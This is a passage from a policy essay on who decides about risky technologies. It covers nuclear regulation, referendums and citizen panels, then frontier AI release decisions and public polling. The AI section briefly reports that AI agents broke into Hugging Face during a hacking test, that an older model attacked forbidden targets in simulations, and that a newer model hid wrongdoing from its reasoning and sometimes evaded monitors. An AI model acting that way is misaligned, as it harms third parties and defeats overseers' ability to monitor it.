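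Citizens who made demands often lost. In a lawsuit over the Hamaoka power station, southwest of Tokyo, residents argued that an earthquake could disable several safety systems at once. Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer, testified for the plant's operator in 2007 that nobody could build anything if they had to allow for every such combination. The court rejected the residents' case that year. Madarame was head of the Nuclear Safety Commission when the tsunami hit Fukushima.

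Local pressure worked better after an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in 2007. The elected governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, could point to the visible damage when pressing the company for an emergency centre that could withstand a strong earthquake. The national regulator had not required one, but TEPCO built one there and another at Fukushima Daiichi. It finished the Fukushima centre only eight months before the tsunami, and staff ran the emergency response from it.

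### What the courts decided

After the accident, ordinary citizens made one important decision, which was to put three former TEPCO executives on trial. Prosecutors had declined to charge them, but Japan lets panels of 11 randomly selected citizens review such decisions. Two panels in turn voted to charge the three with professional negligence, and the second vote was binding. Professional judges acquitted all three in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving men in March 2025.

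The citizens were stricter than the professionals, which gives the claim about elites some support. But they voted with hindsight, and sending someone to trial requires less proof than convicting them.

Shareholders had more success at first. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the disaster. A higher court overturned the award in June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Evacuees have won compensation from TEPCO but not from the government. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court found the state not liable in June 2022.

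That ruling casts doubt on the view that a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the 2008 forecast would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight rooms for the electrical equipment. The dissent seems stronger on the practical question, since keeping some power supplies dry would not have required an exact forecast of the wave. The rulings also don't refute the commission's account of capture, because a court decides whether particular defendants broke a legal duty, and regulators can be too close to an industry without breaking one.

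### A new regulator and another scandal

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which was outside the industry ministry. New rules in 2013 required operators to strengthen their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis and prepare for a total loss of power. Every reactor had to pass a new review before restarting, and some will never restart.

The ministry regained some influence in 2023, when a law gave it the power to approve reactor operation beyond 40 years. The NRA remained responsible for checking that ageing reactors were safe. One of its five commissioners voted against the change. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* reports that in February 2025 the government dropped its stated aim of minimising dependence on nuclear power. It wanted more electricity, partly for AI data centres. Asia Pacific Initiative had already warned that people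 tend to return to old habits once the shock of an accident fades. It also noted that neither government nor parliament seemed to be planning a ten-year review of its own.

On 21 January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident. The reactor was the fifteenth in Japan to resume operation, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that only 11 were running in September. In November TEPCO delayed the plant's next restart by more than a year because it was behind schedule on building a compulsory anti-terrorism facility (Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026)).

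The new system faced its hardest test at the Hamaoka plant, where residents had lost their lawsuit in 2007. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, had to show how strong an earthquake the reactors might face. It told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. In fact, employees had first picked the set they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

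The NRA had broadly approved Chubu's earthquake estimate in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). AP (2026) reports that the NRA discovered the fraud only after a whistleblower contacted it in early 2025. The NRA then stopped the review, and Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026. The company's president and chairman resigned.

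The NRA behaved very differently from NISA once it knew of the problem. But although it was legally independent, it didn't have independent data, and auditors of AI companies may face the same difficulty. The case also counts against the idea that Japanese employees simply obey. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, and that senior managers dismissed them. The outside investigators thought pressure from those at the top to restart the reactors had encouraged the fraud.

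### The American and Soviet records

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation almost forty years before Japan did. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which also ran the Nevada bomb tests, both promoted and regulated civilian reactors. In public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its experts revealed doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the agency of suppressing such doubts. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and energy research and development to a separate agency. The energy crisis was another reason for the change, because Congress wanted one agency to handle research on all energy sources.

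Dividing the agency removed an obvious conflict of interest but did not make the new regulator vigilant. Many of the old regulatory staff moved to the new commission and brought some of their attitudes with them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Kemeny's inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced regulation. A valve had stuck open in a similar way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

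Soviet officials hid dangers from the public and from reactor crews, even though the country had no private power companies to capture a regulator. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 and tests in Lithuania in 1983 had exposed serious flaws in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. For example, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. The designers did not explain this danger properly to the operators. On 26 April 1986 the Chernobyl crew pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a badly managed test, and the reactor exploded.

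After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating the neighbouring city of Pripyat. They announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, and they let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead. That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame. International experts accepted much of this account until 1992, when new information led them to put far more weight on the reactor's design.

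## What happened when citizens were given the decision

Voters in several democracies have decided directly whether to use nuclear power, so for this technology the counterfactual test can use real votes. The table covers ten national referendums. It leaves out local votes and the American freeze referendums, which were about weapons.

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Who called it | Did policy follow? |
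|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Start up the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf? | 64% | 50.5% no | Parliament | Yes. The finished plant never ran |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power? | 76% | 39.1% and 18.9% for two slow plans, 38.7% for closure within ten years | Parliament | Partly. Ten reactors were still running in 2010, the year parliament had set for the end |
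| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three rules that helped the state build and finance nuclear plants? | 65% | 72% to 81% yes | Citizens' petition | Yes, and beyond. Italy closed all its plants by 1990 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal a law allowing new plants? | 55% | 94% yes | Petition led by an opposition party | Yes, though a later government drafted a law to bring nuclear power back |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Close every reactor after 45 years? | 45% | 54% no | Petition by the Green Party | Yes. The government set no closing dates, though one reactor's owner chose to shut it in 2019 |
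| Switzerland, May 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new reactors? | Just over 42% | 58% yes | Petition by the law's opponents | Yes, though the government has since proposed lifting the ban |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors? | Over 50% | 59.5% yes | Citizens' petition | On paper only. The closures went ahead |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Start up the unused fourth plant? | 41% | 53% no | Citizens' petition | Yes |
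| Taiwan, August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant operating if regulators confirm that it is safe? | 29.5% | 74% yes, but too few votes | Parliament's opposition majority | No restart followed at once, but the government later began preparing one |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Use nuclear power to revitalise the economy and end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy? | 63% | 62% yes (provisional) | Parliament's opposition majority | Too early to tell |

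Referendums on nuclear power had mixed results. Austrians and Italians rejected it, the Swiss and Swedes declined to end it quickly, and in Taiwan it won a majority of the votes cast in three of four referendums. Recent accidents mattered. Kirchhof (2020), in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, traces Italy's 1987 vote to the Chernobyl accident the year before. Sweden called its referendum after Three Mile Island, and Italians voted again three months after Fukushima.

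More than five years after Fukushima, Swiss voters rejected a Green plan that would have closed three of the country's five reactors within a year, according to Fortune's *Swiss Reject Plan to Speed Up Exit From Nuclear Energy* (2016). Six months later, they accepted a law that forbids new reactors but lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe. Together, the two votes produced the moderate policy that the government wanted.

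### Taiwan in 2025

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) took office in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland". The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed on 17 May 2025. Within days the opposition parties, which together hold a majority in parliament, called a referendum on restarting it. The vote on 23 August was 4,341,432 to 1,511,693 in favour, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*.

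The proposal failed anyway. Under Taiwan's rules, yes votes must outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of eligible voters. Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026) gives the number required as 5,000,523, so the yes side was 659,091 votes short.

If s is the yes share of valid votes and t is the share of the electorate casting a valid vote, a proposal needs

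s × t ≥ 0.25.

With 74.2% in favour, the restart needed valid votes from 33.7% of the electorate to pass, and it got about 29.3%. A proposal with a bare majority would need 50%, so the result depends as much on turnout as on opinion. In November 2026 a broader pro-nuclear proposal passed with 62% in favour, because local elections on the same day brought far more people to the polls. At the 2025 turnout, it would have won the votes of about 18% of the electorate and failed.

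The two counts also suggest that the 74% in 2025 overstated support for nuclear power. Yes votes rose by 71% between the two votes, while no votes tripled. The questions differed and some people may have changed their minds, but many opponents probably stayed at home in 2025. *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*, a statement by the National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform, the main campaign against the restart, reports that many of the campaign's supporters did not want to take part in a vote they considered unjust.

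One of their complaints was that the whole country was deciding for the people who live near the plant. Seven townships in Pingtung County, where Maanshan is located, voted no. But in Hengchun, the township where the plant is, 60.7% voted yes, on a turnout of only 27.3%. The township head told Focus Taiwan that a restart would bring jobs, while one resident suspected that plant workers had increased the yes vote.

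President Lai Ching-te accepted the 2025 result but said that nuclear safety was a scientific question that one referendum could not fully resolve. His government then moved towards a restart without a new vote. In March 2026 he announced that preparations had begun, citing the AI industry's electricity demand, and the state power company submitted its plan that month. The regulator approved the plan in September, but 聯合新聞網's *重啟首關 核三再運轉計畫完成審查* lists the steps left before the reactors can run, including assessments of ageing, radiation and earthquake resistance and a review of the operating licence. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026), the economics minister gives 2028 as the earliest date. He had earlier warned that inspections could take up to six years.

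Within a year of the 2025 referendum, the losing side was thus getting more of what it wanted than the winners of the 2018 referendum had. The 2018 winners got the closure deadline struck out of the law, but two months later the economics minister ruled out any restarts or extensions. He cited "strong public objection", although nearly 60% of voters had just backed the other side. Rising demand for electricity and fear of a Chinese blockade, which would cut off imported fuel, seem to have influenced the government more than either vote did.

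The government has also kept its options open since the 2026 referendum. Its spokesperson said that any nuclear power would require assured safety, a solution for waste and social consensus (ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026)). The 62% vote seems to be strong evidence of social consensus. Another official pointed out that a 2002 environmental law still commits Taiwan to becoming nuclear-free, according to ABC Color's *El Gobierno taiwanés pide "debate racional" con oposición* (2026).

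### Wording, thresholds and dates

Politicians chose the date of the 2026 vote with turnout in mind. After losing several referendums held on election day in 2018, the DPP used its majority to move referendums to separate dates. The opposition moved them back to election day in 2025, when it had the majority. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist, told the Associated Press that he had seen hardly any discussion of nuclear power during the 2026 campaign. He thought the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, wanted the question on the ballot to bring out its voters for the local elections.

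The wording favoured the yes side in both recent Taiwanese votes. In 2025 citizens voted on whether Maanshan should operate after the authorities had confirmed "that there are no safety concerns", although much of the dispute was about whether anyone could confirm that. The 2026 question presented nuclear power as a way to revitalise the economy, so voters who doubted this had to vote against a proposal described as helping the economy.

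Arne Kaijser, in his chapter of Kirchhof's book, calls Sweden's 1980 vote "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power". All three options on the ballot promised to phase out nuclear power, so anyone who wanted to keep it permanently had nothing to vote for. Two of the options were slow phase-outs with almost the same text, but one added public ownership of large power stations, which let the Social Democrats avoid sharing an option with the conservatives. Both allowed Sweden to finish the reactors it was building, and after the country voted for a phase-out, the number of working reactors rose from six to twelve.

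In 1987 Italians voted to repeal the state's power to choose a nuclear site when local councils would not, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the national electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. None of the ballot questions was about closing a reactor. Governments interpreted the large majorities as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole, which was probably a fair reading a year after Chernobyl.

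Italy also requires half the electorate to turn out, which gives opponents of a proposal a reason to stay at home. Suppose 45% of the electorate supports a repeal and 20% opposes it. If everyone with a view votes, turnout is 65% and the repeal passes. If the opponents stay at home, turnout falls to 45% and the repeal fails. Under Taiwan's rule the repeal would pass either way, because 45% is more than a quarter of the electorate.

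Politicians do not always get the result they planned for. Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, expected to win the 1978 reactor referendum and hinted that he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who had nothing against the reactor seem to have voted no hoping to get rid of him. The no side won by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, but Kreisky stayed on and won the next election. In 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to head off Italy's referendum by suspending its nuclear plans and rewriting the law. Berlusconi said openly that he wanted time for opinion to calm down. Italy's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead on the rewritten law.

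### Were the voters' decisions safer?

Closing a reactor, or never starting it, removes the risk of an accident there, but the electricity then has to come from somewhere else. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. They estimated about 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power.

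Taiwan's two Maanshan reactors could generate about 15 terawatt-hours a year, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). At the rates above, replacing all of that with coal would cause about 375 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 45. Taiwan's power stations and population differ from Europe's, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Nuclear power fell from 19% of Taiwan's electricity in 2011 to zero, and Focus Taiwan reports that fossil fuels filled much of the gap.

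The best-known study of a real phase-out, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, used hourly data on power stations to estimate how each would have run if Germany had not closed about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year among people living downwind, and that the phase-out's total cost was $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gave a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the benefits of the phase-out could exceed its costs only if the danger of nuclear accidents was far greater than the usual estimates.

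The deaths are an estimate that depends on how much pollution is assumed to raise mortality, and the cost also depends on the money value assigned to a life. A more basic criticism is that the study takes Germany's wind and solar farms as given. If the phase-out pushed the government to build more of them, some of their benefit should be credited to it. German coal generation did fall during the 2010s, though it could have fallen faster with the reactors running. The European Union also caps carbon emissions from power stations, so cuts elsewhere may have partly offset Germany's extra emissions, but the cap doesn't help people breathing the smoke. The number of deaths is quite uncertain, but it is hard to find a plausible assumption under which the extra coal did no harm.

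Japan's experience suggests the same conclusion. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that after the country shut its reactors, electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in large cities from 2011 to 2014, more than the Fukushima accident itself had caused. The effect of prices is difficult to separate from other changes after the disaster, including a national campaign to save electricity.

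Neither country held a referendum on any of this. Kirchhof notes that Germany's parliament decided "without a plebiscite". It first legislated for a phase-out in 2002, gave the reactors more time in 2010, and after Fukushima voted by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022. The lives lost are therefore no evidence that referendums are more dangerous than parliaments. They also don't show that politicians imposed a harmful policy on unwilling citizens, because polls in 2011 found clear majorities for leaving nuclear power. But in April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, 59% of Germans polled by Infratest dimap said the decision was wrong. A referendum in 2011 would probably have ended nuclear power, while one in 2023 would probably have kept the remaining reactors open.

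Taiwan is the clearest case in which citizens chose the option with less air pollution and officials did not follow them. Austrian voters may have chosen the more polluting option in 1978, since the electricity companies built a coal-fired station a few kilometres from the unused reactor. Voters were thinking about accidents and waste, and hardly anyone then had good estimates of the harm coal smoke does. No power reactor in Western Europe has had a large release of radiation since, which suggests that Austrians gave up cleaner electricity to avoid a small risk. But averages leave out part of what people fear about nuclear power, the rare accident that forces a whole region to evacuate. A voter who accepts a higher expected number of deaths to rule that out is not necessarily making a mistake.

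### The Cambridge review board

In a referendum, millions of people briefly answer a question that somebody else has written. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a different approach in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that the work could create a new disease. Others, including several Nobel laureates, thought this was unlikely. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, distrusted Harvard and held crowded public hearings in June and July. The city council then asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and set up a review board.

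The city manager picked the members and kept out anyone working in the field, so they were not a random sample of Cambridge. The eight citizens who wrote the report included a nun who worked in a hospital, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, a community activist, a structural engineer, a physician and a philosopher of science.

They met about twice a week for around four months. Scientists on both sides testified, and the members visited laboratories. The members also staged a kind of trial in which advocates for and against the research questioned each other in front of them. Several members later said they had understood almost nothing at first.

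In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal government's safety guidelines, with some additions. They wanted laboratories to train their staff, test their bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics and check whether experimental organisms were surviving in the people who handled them. They also asked for a community representative on each institution's safety committee and a city committee to oversee the research. The council made most of these recommendations law in February, and many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge.

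The board disproves the claim that ordinary people cannot follow a technical dispute well enough to reach a sensible answer. It neither panicked nor simply approved Harvard's request. But its decision does not show that citizens judge better than experts. The board accepted the experts' guidelines and tightened them, and the federal government relaxed those guidelines over the following years as the feared diseases failed to appear. Scientists had also shown restraint without a citizens' board when they paused some of the experiments in 1974. The council asked only whether the laboratory would endanger public health, which left out harder questions about whether people should alter living things this way at all. A single board in a university city, with a physician and an engineer among its members, is also weak evidence about citizens in general.

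### What helped citizens decide

South Korea repeated the experiment with nuclear power and a much larger group. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop work on two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but in 2017 he left the decision to several hundred randomly selected citizens. They studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for three days. At the start, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them, but 53% also said the country should rely less on nuclear power in future. Moon followed both recommendations, although the first went against his promise.

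Time was probably the most important thing that people had in Cambridge and South Korea and usually lack in referendums. Taiwan's 2025 referendum took place 95 days after parliament called it, and for much of that time an election to recall members of parliament occupied the public. Li, Ho and Chen found in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum* that online discussion of the referendum hardly began until late July.

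Hearing both sides did not help much when nobody could check their claims. Taiwan held five televised forums in 2025, with speakers for and against the restart. At one of them, an opponent read out a letter blaming the Fukushima accident for more than 300 cases of thyroid cancer in children. Li and colleagues found that the research did not support this claim. Supporters of the restart answered with a letter from another "Fukushima girl", whose photograph showed signs of being AI-generated. Television viewers could not question the speakers, whereas the Cambridge board could call a witness back and ask again.

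A real choice also has to include the answers people are likely to want. The Cambridge board could say "yes, with conditions", and the Koreans could finish two reactors while asking for fewer reactors later. Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power, and Taiwanese who wanted a safety review before deciding, could not vote for what they wanted. The survey experiments on Iran had the same problem when they offered only bombing or invasion.

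Finally, someone has to carry out the decision. The Cambridge board and the Korean panel had no legal power, but their decisions were carried out because Moon had promised in advance to accept the panel's answer and the Cambridge council had halted the research until its board reported. Taiwan's 2018 referendum did change the law, but ministers had not promised to follow the result, and repealing a deadline did not oblige them to keep any reactor open.

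## Who decides about advanced AI, and what the public wants

Voters have closed some nuclear reactors and kept others open, but no country appears to have held a national vote on releasing an AI model. The companies that build frontier AI decide for themselves whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, although it had just rated Astra's hacking ability at the highest level in its own safety rules. What OpenAI has published about the decision shows who made it and who could have stopped it.

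### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI wrote its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the framework, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

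The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, studies the test results, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company may invite outside experts and testers, but none of them has a veto. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The company sets that standard too, so it can decide when to resume development.

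On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It had reached this view only the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

That summer, some of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards during training. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and delayed a large training run for future versions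 of Astra until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking functions.

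The evidence for the safeguards came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has further filters for requests the model doesn't refuse. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, the older model tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra reveals less of its wrongdoing in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to.

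These results may well have justified the release, but OpenAI itself measured the danger, set the standard and decided that it had met it, and it stood to earn money from the release. Much of the damage from a serious cyberattack would fall on people who had never agreed to the risk. Whether the release counts as misuse depends on how much risk remained, which outsiders can't work out from OpenAI's figures alone.

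OpenAI did show restraint to its own disadvantage. It delayed Astra and later chose not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In that case too, the company set the bar and judged the model against it.

### Who outside the company could have refused

The American government reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company took part voluntarily. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that these reviews can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, but the White House has not published the framework for them. Citizens therefore can't tell what the review required of Astra or whether the model could have failed it.

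Officials can restrict access to a model as well as review it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had released Fable 5 three days earlier. It could not immediately check every user's citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that the head of Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also competes with it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, and said the demonstration it had reviewed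 exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Later that month, OpenAI agreed to let the government preview its latest models after the White House raised worries about GPT-5.6, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). So the president's officials could probably have stopped or delayed Astra. But only a few people hold this veto too, and they used it in June through an export order that did not explain their concern. Congress had no say in either case. Altman said he had expected Congress to pass basic rules after he testified in 2023.

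### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want someone other than AI companies to set safety standards for AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

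The pollsters also asked how fast companies should develop AI. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one, according to Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The first two groups add up to 77%, but most of them wanted a slowdown rather than a pause.

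최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that 81% of the 1,202 adults thought safety should come before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, while fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it too fast.

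Both polls came after a summer of alarming news, but public support for slower development predates that summer. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, has commissioned polls on the subject since 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* and Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describe three of them.

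| Poll | Choice | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| TIME, 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Transformer, 2025 | Safety rules and government approval before release, or no regulation of developers | 73% | 7% |
| Transformer, 2025 | Ban more powerful systems, or have no regulation | 48% | 18% |

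Support for caution drops from 73% to 48% when the cautious option changes from government approval to a ban. People seem to prefer controlling the technology to banning it. Some of the wording also favored the sponsor's position. In another question from the 2024 poll, the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and three-quarters of voters in each party chose it.

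Europeans and South Koreans also want oversight. Starting in spring 2024, researchers surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries and found that majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images. Social Europe reports that support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Amodei's warnings of September 2026 can't have caused these answers, but heads of AI companies had been warning of the dangers since at least 2023.

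### How firm are these opinions?

In the nuclear experiments, people's answers changed when they heard a good argument for the other side. None of these AI pollsters appears to have given a random group of respondents the best case for developing AI quickly, such as new medicines or the danger of a Chinese lead. The 11-country survey came closest to such a test, when its respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, somewhat lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. A believable promise of benefits might therefore weaken the demand for regulation, at least in the workplace.

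People can also answer these questions without knowing much about the technology. A survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public-relations firm Bryson Gillette found that 58% opposed companies building "superintelligent" AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). These opinions could change quickly, because they concern a system that does not exist and are based on a one-line definition.

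Comparing the public with experts gives some idea of how learning more about AI might change people's views. Anthropic's Jack Clark thought the 2023 poll showed elite and popular opinion diverging. Pew Research Center tested this in 2024 by surveying American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. If learning more led people to think like the experts, they might become much more hopeful and still want regulation. But the experts work in the field, so their optimism may come from their jobs as much as from their knowledge.

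The more serious weakness is that most voters care little about AI. A poll for a group founded by Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, found that Democrats and Republicans alike wanted the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide the future of AI. But the 1,502 registered voters polled ranked AI last of 13 issues (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*).

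### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of the US Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argues that anger over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, helped the party in important races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

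It is less clear that people were voting about AI. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% named AI as the main reason for their vote, the lowest of all the options (Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. Both findings can be true, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason.

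Voters decided directly on data centres in 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. The votes were binding, and a town that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue, so the results are better evidence than any poll of what voters think about local data centres. They don't show whether voters think OpenAI should have released Astra, which was not on any ballot. CBS News' earlier polling found that people worried about the effects on the environment and local resources, and voters can oppose a data centre for those reasons without having any view on hacking tools.

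Much of the campaign money came from people in the AI industry, who funded both sides. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

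Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted only competitive races and found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the first twelve. That count combines the two industries, and the largest cryptocurrency group alone spent $166 million. In the best-known contest over AI, a Democratic primary in New York, Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

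Money may matter more after the election. A bill needs to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then survive a possible presidential veto. A group that wants no new rules has to stop it at only one of these stages. Leaders who don't expect to lose office over the issue could therefore ignore the public majority for independent standards, just as the 91% who wanted a cap on nuclear arsenals were ignored.

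### Quarrels among AI leaders

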